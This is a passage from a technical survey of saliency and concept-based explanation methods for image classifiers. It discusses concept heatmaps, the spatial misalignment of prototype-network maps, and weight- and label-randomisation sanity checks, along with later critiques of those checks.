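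None of this makes the explanation less exact for someone who plans to use FaCT as the classifier, because the rebuilt model is the one that labels the photographs. An auditor of a B-cos network already in use needs more evidence. A direct test would be to alter the wheels or windows in the photographs, run both models on them, and check whether their logits change by similar amounts.

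## Concept heatmaps made by enlarging, cropping or backpropagating

FaCT's two sums require a dynamic-linear network, but most image classifiers have ordinary layers with biases. To locate a concept in one of these, researchers usually measure the concept's strength in the activation vectors of a late layer, then use a separate procedure to relate that measurement to the pixels.

### Factors and crops

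Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *CRAFT*, start from photographs that the network gives the same label, such as "parachute". They cut random crops from the photographs, resize each crop to fill the network's input, and average its activation vectors over all positions. The averages form the rows of a matrix $A$, which they approximate by the product of two smaller matrices without negative entries:

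$$A \approx U W^{\top}, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0.$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, and $U$ holds the amount of each concept in each crop. This is non-negative matrix factorisation, which assumes that the activations are non-negative, as they are after a ReLU, and that a few concepts can reconstruct them well.

The crops with the largest amounts of a concept illustrate it. The network received only the crop, so whatever produced the response must be inside it. But a wheel that fills the input is a different image from a wheel at the bottom of a bus, and the crops don't show where the concept is in a new photograph.

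For a new photograph, Fel and colleagues keep $W$ fixed and search for the non-negative concept amounts that best rebuild the photograph's activations. They then use implicit differentiation to calculate how these amounts would change if the activations changed slightly, without tracing every step of the search. This lets any gradient-based saliency method explain the amount of a concept as if it were a logit. The published heatmaps use Grad-CAM, so they are coarse grids enlarged to the size of the photograph. A simpler alternative is to solve for the amounts at each position separately and enlarge the resulting grid.

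In one example, a ResNet-50 labels an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel, and the two most influential concepts appear to be dirt and ski trousers. Fel and colleagues also asked people to predict a classifier's answers for photographs of huskies and wolves. In the last session, participants were right 95.5% of the time with CRAFT, 85.1% with its concepts but no heatmaps, 84.1% with Grad-CAM and 62.9% without explanations. The heatmaps seem to have helped, though the experiment measured their usefulness, not their faithfulness. On a harder task with two species of fox, participants with CRAFT did worse than those without explanations.

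### Relevance through one channel

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, treat a single channel as a concept. A channel is the number at one fixed place in every activation vector of a layer. Their method extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with a logit and divides it backwards through the network. If input $i$ has the value $a_i$ and reaches unit $j$ with weight $w_{ij}$, it sends $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$. The basic rule divides the unit's relevance $R_j$ in proportion to these amounts:

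$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}.$$

The shares of each unit add up to its relevance, so every layer has the same total as the layer above, and the pixel scores add up to the logit. For the earlier unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 3)$ at (2, 1), the inputs contribute 4 and 1, so the rule splits the output of 2 into 1.6 and 0.4. The rule gives no share to the bias, so the bias of −3 reduces both shares in proportion. A version that treats the bias as another input gives the pixels the same scores as gradient times input.

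A conserved total can contain large amounts that cancel. If a unit receives 5 and −4.9, the basic rule splits a relevance of 1 into 50 and −49. Practical versions change the rule to avoid this, but Sixt and colleagues found that the common version, which passes back only positive shares, produces maps that hardly depend on the later layers.

To explain one concept, Achtibat and colleagues set the relevance of every other channel in the chosen layer to zero and continue backwards from there:

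$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, \delta_{jc}\, R_j.$$

Here $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if unit $j$ belongs to channel $c$ and 0 otherwise. The values in the resulting map add up to the channel's relevance for the class. If all the relevance passes through that layer, the maps of its channels add up to the ordinary relevance map. These maps are similar to FaCT's contribution maps, except that the explanation method, not the layers themselves, determines how the credit is divided.

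Four channels of a VGG-16 that respond to buttons or keys show why relevance can be more informative than activation. Their activation maps look alike, but for a photograph of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons have mostly positive relevance and the channel for keyboard layouts has negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs reverse.

The method also works on networks already in use, and computing a concept map takes about as long as a backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues used it to trace a watermark on a photograph of a safe to several channels of a pretrained VGG-16. One of these channels also contributed to the classes "whistle", "mop" and "can opener", whose photographs had similar watermarks, and it helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and spiders' webs. Removing the channel could therefore harm correct classifications.

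In a user study, participants judged whether a black border around a photograph had influenced a classifier's prediction. Achtibat and colleagues had trained one classifier to rely on the border and another not to, so they knew the right answers.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
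| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Participants who saw integrated gradients did little better than chance but were the most confident. The concept explanations also included example images for each channel, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the heatmaps. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that treating each channel as a concept is a simplification.

### Maps for concepts that users choose

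A user may have a particular concept in mind, such as stripes, and want to know where the network detects it. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, start with a set of example images of the concept, typically 30 from a search engine, and a set of random images. They average the feature maps of each set and subtract the random average from the concept average. Averaging this difference over all positions leaves one weight $p_k$ per channel. With $A^k_{ij}$ for channel $k$ at position $(i, j)$, the concept map of a new photograph is

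$$M_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k p_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

This is Grad-CAM's formula with the concept's weights in place of the averaged gradients. De Santis and colleagues then rescale the map and lay it over the photograph. They set the scale's upper limit from typical high values in the concept examples and its lower limit from those in the random images.

The weights capture whatever distinguishes the examples from the random images. If all the examples of wheels also show asphalt, the wheel map will probably highlight asphalt too.

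The concept map does not depend on any class. To estimate the concept's effect on a label, De Santis and colleagues use integrated gradients from an all-zero feature map to the actual one. They keep the positive attributions and weight them by how closely each channel matches the concept and how bright the concept map is at each position. For a photograph of an ox that a network labelled "dalmatian", the "spotted" concept accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. The contributions of different concepts may not add up to the logit, because overlapping concepts can receive credit for the same activations.

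### What enlarging a grid assumes

A late layer often has a 7 × 7 grid for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. Enlarging the grid gives each cell a block of 32 × 32 pixels, usually with smooth transitions between blocks. This assumes that a cell's value describes the pixels beneath it.

A cell's receptive field is the set of pixels that can affect it. A layer that combines each cell of this grid with its eight neighbours widens the receptive field by two cells, or 64 pixels. Even if each cell initially depended only on its own block, three such layers would widen the central cell's receptive field to 32 + 3 × 64 = 224 pixels, the width of the photograph. The earlier layers widen it further.

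Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, calculated receptive fields for networks commonly used with enlarged maps. In most of them, the average receptive field covered the whole image, and the smallest average was about 70% of the image. They also object to smooth enlargement because it can make 49 measurements look like a separate score for every pixel.

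However, a receptive field contains every pixel that could affect a cell, including pixels with almost no effect. If the pixels near the centre have most of the influence, the enlarged map could still be a reasonable approximation. This has to be tested experimentally, and researchers have done the most direct experiments on prototype networks.

### Tests on prototype networks

ProtoPNet, the network in *This Looks Like That* (2018), explains its label for a bird by showing part of the photograph next to a similar part of a training photograph. It learns a set of reference vectors, called prototypes, and then replaces each one with the closest activation vector from a training photograph. For a new photograph, it measures the distance $d$ between a prototype and the activation vector at every position, and converts it into a similarity:

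$$s = \log \frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. ProtoPNet keeps the highest similarity for each prototype and computes the logits as weighted sums of these values. The similarities are therefore part of the forward pass, but the heatmap is made separately by enlarging the grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and drawing a box around the highest 5% of values. ProtoTree, a related network that uses the similarities in a decision tree, sets all cells except the highest to zero before enlarging the grid.

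Carmichael and colleagues point out that if the grid were transposed, so that rows became columns, it would no longer line up with the photograph. In ProtoPNet this would not change any logit, because only the highest similarity counts, but it would move the heatmaps. The forward pass therefore doesn't guarantee that the heatmap is in the right place.

In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues tested enlarged maps on photographs of birds and cars. They blacked out the highest-scored pixels, up to 2% of the image, and measured how much of the similarity remained at the original position. In a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, 2% is about 1,000 pixels, roughly the area of one cell's block. They compared the enlarged maps with SmoothGrad times input and with prototype relevance propagation, a form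 of layer-wise relevance propagation with an added rule for the similarity calculation. A shorter version, *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), also included random maps in the comparison. The table gives the average share of the similarity that remained in test photographs for networks based on ResNet-50; lower values are better.

| Map | ProtoPNet, cropped birds | ProtoPNet, cars | ProtoTree, birds | ProtoTree, cars |
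|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged similarities | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| SmoothGrad times input | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Enlarging gave the worst maps of the three methods in every column, and for ProtoTree its maps were only slightly better than random ones. The differences were smaller for cropped photographs, probably because the bird fills most of the image and a map is likely to land on it.

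These errors can make a network look biased when it is not. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a map as showing background if less than 5% of its top pixels lay on the bird. By this standard, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes showed background when mapped by enlarging, compared with 8.7% for SmoothGrad times input and 0.5% for relevance propagation. For matching parts of test photographs, the figures were 51.9%, 14.5% and 0.5%. The deletion results are a good reason to prefer the lowest figures, though a map on the bird does not show that the network used a feature a person would recognise.

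Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, drew a box around the highest 10% of values in the enlarged map of the most active prototype. They left the pixels inside the box unchanged and made small changes to those outside it in 40 steps, each chosen to lower the prototype's similarity. If the similarity depended only on the pixels inside the box, it would have stayed the same.

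| Network | Fall in similarity | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

For ProtoPNet, an average of 13.5 more prototypes from other classes overtook the original one. Sacha and colleagues suggest that TesNet is more stable because it compares vectors by projection instead of distance.

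These changes were designed to do as much damage as possible, so the results show that pixels outside the box can matter, but they don't measure how much those pixels contributed to the original similarity. A FaCT heatmap could fail the same test, because changing a pixel with a small contribution can have a large effect. The test is still a fair check of the usual interpretation of a ProtoPNet box, that the network compared the boxed part of one bird with a part of another.

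Sacha and colleagues also reduced the problem by changing how the model was trained. They penalised differences between the similarity maps of a full photograph and of a copy with everything outside the highlighted area masked, and they covered random rectangles in the training images. These changes reduced ProtoPNet's fall in similarity to 1.7%, with an initial accuracy of 76.5%.

Carmichael and colleagues instead limited the receptive field and drew it on the photograph. Their map gives every pixel the highest similarity among the cells that can depend on it. They tested it by starting with random noise and restoring the photograph's pixels in order of their scores. For a network based on VGG-19, restoring the original similarity took 43.4% of the pixels with their map and 92.9% with the enlarged map. Pixels outside a cell's receptive field can't affect the cell, but the map can't distinguish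 between those inside, so it is useless when the receptive field covers the whole image. Smaller receptive fields also reduced accuracy. A network with an average field of about 10% of the image classified 75.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 80.1% for one with a field of 70%.

In this test, relevance propagation needed 25.4% of the pixels on a ResNet-18, compared with 96.8% for the enlarged map, but on a ResNet-50 it needed all of them, compared with 97.8% for the enlarged map. The advantage Xu-Darme and colleagues found for relevance propagation may therefore depend on the network and on how the test alters the image.

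### Prototypes on B-cos layers

Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues (2025), in *COMiX*, avoid enlarging by using a B-cos network, whose input-dependent matrix has a row for each feature in the last layer. COMiX first finds the training image with the most similar features overall and takes its label as a provisional answer. It then selects the features most informative about that class. For each selected feature, it finds the training images with the closest values, and it decides the final answer by a vote among the labels of these images. The explanation shows the matrix rows for the test image and for the training images used in the vote.

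The heatmaps show the features that COMiX compares, but each comparison uses only one number per image. A wheel in the test photograph and a clock in a training photograph could produce the same number. The heatmaps would show both regions correctly, but the network would not have compared the regions with each other, so the viewer would still have to judge whether they look alike.

COMiX reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77.8% for the B-cos transformer it builds on. When Sivaprasad and colleagues inserted pixels in order of importance, COMiX scored 0.74, while the best of six Grad-CAM-style methods scored 0.49. When they deleted pixels, where a lower score is better, COMiX scored 0.121, worse than all six other methods, which scored between 0.110 and 0.118. They took the other methods' scores from an earlier paper, so differences between the networks may account for part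 of both results.

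## Randomisation tests of saliency maps

A randomisation test replaces what the network has learned with noise and keeps the photograph as it is, whereas the tests on prototype networks altered the photograph and measured the network's response. Adebayo and colleagues, who introduced randomisation tests for saliency maps, reasoned that if a map stays the same, it cannot depend on what the network learned. An engineer could not use such a map to find a fault in the school bus classifier, because a network that had never seen a bus would produce the same map.

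They generalise the idea to invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that leave the explanation unchanged. Every method has some. Integrated gradients, for example, gives the same map for any two networks that compute the same function. An invariance makes a method unsuitable only for tasks in which the map must respond to that kind of change.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

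In the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues computed a map for a trained network, replaced some or all of its weights with random numbers, and computed the map again. In the cascading version, they randomised the top layer, which produces the logits, then also the layer below it, and so on down to the layer nearest the pixels. After the first step, the network still detects wheels and windows, but the "school bus" logit is an arbitrary mixture of what it detects. After the last step, none of the learned weights remain. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact, to find out which layers a map depends on.

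The label test still trains the network, but on labels unrelated to the images. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it predicted the shuffled label for more than 95% of them. The network can only do this by memorising the images, and on new images it does no better than guessing. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the true diagnoses, the maps could not show how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

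| Network | Images | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | ImageNet photographs | Weights, in 17 steps |
| Small convolutional network | Handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion MNIST) | Weights and labels |
| Fully connected network | The same digits and clothing | Weights and labels |
| Inception v4 | X-rays for estimating children's bone age | All weights at once |

The label test therefore provides evidence only from small greyscale images. The weight test covers a large classifier of photographs, and its results were the same whether the random weights came from a normal or a uniform distribution.

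### Four measures of similarity

To measure how much a map had changed, Adebayo and colleagues first used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels in two maps. If $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s ranks in the two maps, and no two of the $n$ pixels tie, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. They computed it once with the signs of the scores and once with absolute values, and the two results can differ greatly. Suppose four pixels score 4, −3, 2 and −1 before randomisation and 4, 3, −2 and −1 after it. The absolute values are the same, so the absolute correlation is 1. With signs, the ranks are 4, 1, 3, 2 and 4, 3, 1, 2, which gives a correlation of 0.2. In a map with thousands of pixels, keeping every absolute value and choosing the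 signs at random would bring the signed correlation to about 0.

The other two measures treat the maps as pictures, and Adebayo and colleagues used them only for ImageNet. The structural similarity index moves a small window over both maps and compares the average, contrast and local pattern inside it. The histogram of gradients divides each map into cells of 16 × 16 pixels and counts the directions in which the brightness changes in each cell, so its gradients are those of the picture, not of a logit. The similarity is then the Pearson correlation between the two sets of counts, which compares their values instead of their ranks.

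To check what a low score looks like, they compared saliency maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with maps of pure noise. All four measures averaged within 0.005 of zero. Values well above zero therefore indicate a real resemblance, but neither this comparison nor the tests themselves set a threshold for how much resemblance is too much.

### Which maps changed

The plain gradient passed. Its map changed visibly as the layers of Inception v3 were randomised from the top down, and its signed rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. In the label test, the gradient and SmoothGrad maps both changed substantially.

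Adebayo and colleagues also report that Grad-CAM passes. Its maps changed when the network's weights were randomised, and broke up into disconnected patches when the network was trained on random labels. However, the structural similarity between its maps before and after randomising the weights of Inception v3 stayed near the top of the scale, close to the scores of the methods that failed. One possible reason is that a Grad-CAM map is a coarse grid enlarged to the size of the photograph, so most of the small windows that this measure compares contain a smooth patch both before and after randomisation.

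Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed the weight test on every network and dataset. Their maps hardly changed when a single layer was randomised, or even when all the learned weights were. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map, which responds to the weights, by the guided backpropagation map, which hardly does, and the second evidently determines most of what a viewer sees. For the bone X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues could not tell the guided map of the trained Inception v4 from that of a fully random one.

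In the label test, the guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat. But for a handwritten zero, the map from the network trained on shuffled labels still had positive scores on most of the digit, so it would have looked like a sensible explanation.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients are harder to classify. In the weight test on a photograph of a junco, a small bird, both methods' maps still showed a recognisable bird after several blocks of the network had been randomised. The absolute rank correlation and both picture measures also stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero about as quickly as the gradient's. Similarly, in the label test, many signs reversed but the shape of the digit stayed clear.

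So the scores of these two methods do depend on the weights, but much of this dependence is in the signs, which many displays discard. Someone looking at a heatmap of absolute values might therefore miss a change in the network that the signed scores would show. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate explanation.

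### Why the object stays visible

A linear model shows most simply why these methods differ. For $f(x) = w \cdot x$, the gradient for pixel $i$ is $w_i$ for every photograph. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the photograph, so it gives the same map. If the weights are random, the map is pure noise with no trace of the object.

Integrated gradients, with baseline $x'$, gives

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i')\, w_i.$$

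With random weights, this map is the photograph, or its difference from the baseline, multiplied by noise. A pixel equal to the baseline scores 0 whatever its weight. A pixel far from the baseline tends to get a large positive or negative score, with its weight determining the sign and how large the score is.

Real networks are not linear, so Adebayo and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photographs. They multiplied each photograph by two unrelated sets of random numbers in place of gradients. The two products stayed similar even when the random numbers differed drastically, which means the photograph dominated the product. The researchers conclude that methods that multiply the input by gradients could mostly return the input whenever the gradients look like noise, as they usually do.

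The effect is stronger for images with an empty background. Suppose a digit covers a fifth of the pixels, every other pixel is 0, and the two sets of gradients are unrelated. In both products, the background pixels tie for the lowest absolute score and the digit pixels rank above them. The rank correlation is therefore about 0.98 for absolute scores, but about 0 for signed scores.

The pixel contributions in a B-cos network are also products of weights and pixel values, so they could have the same problem. The six-number encoding should make it much milder. If the weights were random and of similar size everywhere, differences in pixel values would typically make one pixel's contribution at most 1.4 times as large as another's. Converted networks are more prone to the problem because pixels of average colour still contribute nothing.

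### Edges from an untrained layer

Multiplication by the input does not explain why a map made only of gradients can also show outlines. For this, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single convolutional layer. It applies one 3 × 3 filter $w$ at every position of a greyscale image, replaces negative results with zero and adds up the rest. For a pixel $p$ away from the border, let $N(p)$ be the 3 × 3 block of positions centred on it. Let $a_q$ be 1 if the unit at position $q$ is on and 0 if it is off, and let $w_{q-p}$ be the weight by which this unit multiplies pixel $p$. The gradient for the pixel is

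$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{q \in N(p)} a_q\, w_{q-p}.$$

In this formula, pixel values affect the gradient only by determining which units in the 3 × 3 neighbourhood are on. This pattern, and therefore the gradient, is the same throughout an evenly lit area and changes where the brightness jumps.

A single row of pixels is enough to show this. In this example, each unit adds its own pixel and the one to its left, and subtracts the one to its right. The table shows eight pixels from a longer row that is dark on the left and bright on the right.

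| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unit before the ReLU | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient for the pixel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the unit at position 4 is off. The gradient is 1 everywhere except next to the boundary, even though the bright area is five times as bright as the dark one. The map therefore marks the edge even though the filter has learned nothing.

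Adebayo and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that something similar happens in networks with many convolutional layers. They also note that randomly initialised networks already have some structure. Other researchers have used such networks to remove noise from images or fill in missing parts, with no further training data. A map that ignores the weights may therefore still carry some information about the architecture, though this is useful only for studying the architecture itself.

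An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, is the extreme case because it uses no classifier and no training data. Adebayo and colleagues placed its output beside saliency maps from Inception v3 for a junco, an ear of corn and a terrier. The maps most similar to it came from guided backpropagation and its variants, whose maps had barely changed when the network's weights were randomised. When they set everything in a photograph except the detected edges to zero, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM produced maps much like those of the full photograph.

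The comparison with an edge detector weakens the case for trusting a saliency map because it looks plausible. Most photographs in these datasets show one main object with clear edges, so any procedure that marks edges will mark the object. A viewer who already knows the label will then find the beak or the ears in the map and assume they are the reason for the classification. The map could still be correct, since a classifier might well rely on outlines.

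### Repeats on other classifiers

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, a 2021 replication, found the same division between methods that use true gradients and methods that alter them. It reports that the maps of every method with an unmodified backward pass changed when the weights were randomised. For integrated gradients on an Inception network, the rank correlation fell close to zero once the last layer was randomised and stayed there.

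The test can also change how another score is interpreted, as a more recent case shows. In *FedXCrop*, Saini and Manikandan (2026) trained a MobileNetV2 network to recognise crop diseases in photographs of leaves, with 99.4% accuracy. They ran the cascade on 40 photographs of apple leaves and measured the rank correlation between the resulting maps and the originals. Their SmoothGrad maps used absolute gradients.

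| Part of the network randomised | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the late blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Also the middle blocks | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Also the early blocks | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Saini and Manikandan judge that SmoothGrad partly fails, although it had seemed better than Grad-CAM at finding the disease. Its highest-scored pixel fell on diseased tissue in 62% of the photographs, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM. They identified diseased tissue by its colour, since the dataset has no annotations. Diseased spots stand out in colour and texture, so a method that responded mainly to contrast would also find them.

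They attribute the high correlations to image structure unrelated to what the classifier learned. The lower half of the table does not fit this explanation very well. If the image alone determined the map, the correlation would have stayed high to the end, but it fell to about a quarter. The SmoothGrad map seems to depend mainly on learned weights in the layers below the last block, and much less on how the classifier combines those layers' outputs into a diagnosis.

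### Object detectors

An object detector returns a class and box coordinates for each object it finds in a photograph. A saliency map can explain any of these outputs, such as the position of the left edge of the box around a person. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) applied both randomisation tests to detectors, using guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad.

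For the weight test, they took 15 photographs of everyday scenes and three detectors, and compared maps by structural similarity and by eye. They scored the visual comparison on six criteria. A method gained points if the map of the randomised detector had a different texture or range of values, or covered more than one object. It lost points if that map looked like an edge detector's output, showed only the object in question, or contained artefacts such as a checkerboard. A higher total, up to 7, means that the map responded more to the weights. SmoothGrad did not change the totals.

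| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the saliency method, but their explanation of one result weakens this conclusion. Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none. The method that scored 7 on that detector was therefore identical to the plain gradient, and its score doesn't contradict guided backpropagation's failure on classifiers. On Faster R-CNN, where guided backpropagation did alter the gradient, it scored far below integrated gradients.

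The criteria also mix how a map looks with whether it depends on the weights. An ugly checkerboard in the map of a random network does not imply that the map is independent of the weights. The checkerboard can also make the numerical measure misleading. On Faster R-CNN, the structural similarity of the guided maps stayed fairly high partly because of this repeating pattern, even where the pattern had shifted across the image.

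For the label test, they trained an SSD detector on sonar images of marine debris, with random class labels and noisy box coordinates, until it fitted the training set well. All the maps differed from those of the properly trained detector. Some highlighted different parts of the object, while others differed only in sharpness and the size of the values.

Whether this counts as a pass depends on how much change the test requires. When discussing their results, Padmanabhan and colleagues say that every method passes both tests, since every map changed in some way, but in their conclusion they write that only EfficientDet-D0 produces explanations that pass both. With 15 photographs and no agreed threshold, the data could support either statement.

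### A transformer that adds up patches

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, applied the weight test to a network with a built-in map. An ordinary vision transformer mixes information between the patches of an image at every layer. Their network, HiT (short for Hindered Transformer), removes most of this mixing. It processes each patch separately and collects the results in a class vector, which only the attention steps can change, and only by adding to it. With $L$ layers and $P$ patches, the final class vector is

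$$t_L = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{p=1}^{P} \left[ v_{lp} + \frac{b_l}{P} + \frac{t_0}{LP} \right].$$

Here $v_{lp}$ is what patch $p$ adds at layer $l$, $b_l$ is that layer's bias and $t_0$ is the starting value of the class vector. A linear classifier converts the class vector into logits, so applying it to each patch's share gives a map that adds up to the logit. HiT keeps its biases and divides them equally among the patches, which makes the sum complete but gives every patch some credit unrelated to its content. The standard version also merges neighbouring patches at two points to improve accuracy, and divides their credit equally. It classifies 75.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 81.1% for a conventional transformer of similar size.

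Jeanneret and colleagues randomised HiT's layers from the top down and measured the absolute rank and Pearson correlations between each resulting map and the original. Randomising the linear classifier alone brought both below 0.5, with the rank correlation falling further. Both then levelled off as more layers were randomised. This shows that HiT's map depends on the learned weights, most of all the classifier's. Jeanneret and colleagues also take the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", which goes beyond the result.

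An exact sum does not guarantee that a map will pass a randomisation test. If random weights change the logit, the contributions must add up to a new total, but multiplying every contribution by the same positive number would achieve that without showing up in either correlation. Gradient times input is also complete in a network without biases, yet it can still leave the object visible when the weights are random. HiT's result on the test is therefore evidence in its favour that is separate from its exact sum.

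### Comparing random networks with each other

A correlation of 0.4 or 0.5 is hard to judge without knowing how strongly the maps of two unrelated networks correlate. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) measured this baseline for a weather-forecasting network. They randomised all its weights five times with different seeds, then compared the trained network's maps with those of the random networks, and the random networks' maps with each other.

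For integrated gradients, the trained network's maps were less similar to the random networks' maps than the random networks' maps were to each other, so training had moved the maps away from what the architecture produces by itself. The trained network's maps also had almost no spatial correlation with the input weather data. Gradient times input did about as well. Lucatelli and colleagues note that integrated gradients did fairly well here despite its reputation for doing badly in such tests. They used the signed Pearson correlation because most entries in their maps were close to zero, which would have inflated a rank correlation, as the empty background of a digit does.

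Researchers now often run a weight randomisation test alongside other measures. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, studied eleven image classifiers and found that pretraining made explanations depend more on the learned weights but did not consistently make them fall on the annotated regions. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test on a VGG-16 only as a complementary check, because the test has known shortcomings. One is that the result can depend on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passes a modified version of the test.

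Comparison with a random network can also test other interpretability methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which standard brain-scan analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper proposes running every interpretability method on both the trained network and a randomised copy, and reporting a finding only if it is stronger in the trained one. In one example, a simple classifier predicts the sentiment of film reviews with better than trivial accuracy from the activations of a language model with entirely random weights. The paper also cites work in which sparse autoencoders found seemingly interpretable features in random transformers. For FaCT, the equivalent control would be a dictionary trained on the activations of a B-cos network with random weights.

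## What randomisation tests can and cannot decide

Integrated gradients can pass or fail the weight randomisation test, depending on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. This was the first of several disputes about these tests. Later critics questioned the similarity measures, the practice of randomising only some layers, and the choice of images.

### Signs and empty pixels

*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), a workshop paper that preceded the full set of tests, reported that trained and random networks had similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to invent integrated gradients, defended the method in *A Note about*. They attributed the high rank correlation between the maps to the workshop paper's use of absolute values and its inclusion of black pixels. These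 pixels make up nearly 80% of a typical image of a handwritten digit, and they score 0 whatever the weights are because the baseline is black.

Sundararajan and Taly repeated the cascade on 50 digits with different ways of comparing the maps:

| Scores compared | Rank correlation after randomisation |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | Close to 1 |
| Absolute values, only pixels that are not black | About 0.4 |
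| Signed values, all pixels | 0 |

The correlation of 0.4 comes from multiplying by the pixel values, which stay the same when the weights change. Multiplying the same digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers gives an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as for the random network's map.

They also plotted positive and negative scores separately. As the network became random, parts of a handwritten 8 flipped from positive to negative, and the continuous strokes in the original map broke into pieces. The total score fell towards 0, because it has to match the difference between two logits and the random network no longer gave the digit's label a high logit. Scaling each heatmap to its own minimum and maximum hides that fall.

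In their later paper, Adebayo and colleagues reported both signed and absolute correlations, so the remaining disagreement is about which to use. The signed correlation is better for detecting dependence on the weights, while the absolute correlation is better for judging what a viewer of an unsigned heatmap would notice. Sundararajan and Taly accepted that people look at pictures rather than numbers, and that nobody yet knew how viewers interpret the difference. They also said that their results do not show that integrated gradients can be trusted.

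*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* measures the effect of the multiplication on a larger network. On an Inception classifier, leaving out the multiplication roughly halved the structural similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, while the rank correlation was near zero either way. For a language model that classified film reviews, the maps changed quickly with or without the multiplication. A word's score is a sum over the numbers that encode the word, so positive and negative products can cancel, and those numbers contain no outlines for the multiplication to preserve. The paper recommends comparing maps made with and without the multiplication.

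### Why noise gets the best score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the similarity measures themselves. For a small window in two maps $A$ and $B$, structural similarity is

$$\frac{k_2 + 2c}{k_2 + v_A + v_B} \cdot \frac{k_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{k_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}.$$

Here $m$ is a map's average score in the window, $v$ its variance, $c$ the covariance between the two maps, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are small constants. Suppose the averages are equal, both variances are 1 and $k_2$ is 0.01. A covariance of 0.5 then gives a similarity of about 0.5, and a covariance of 0 gives about 0.005.

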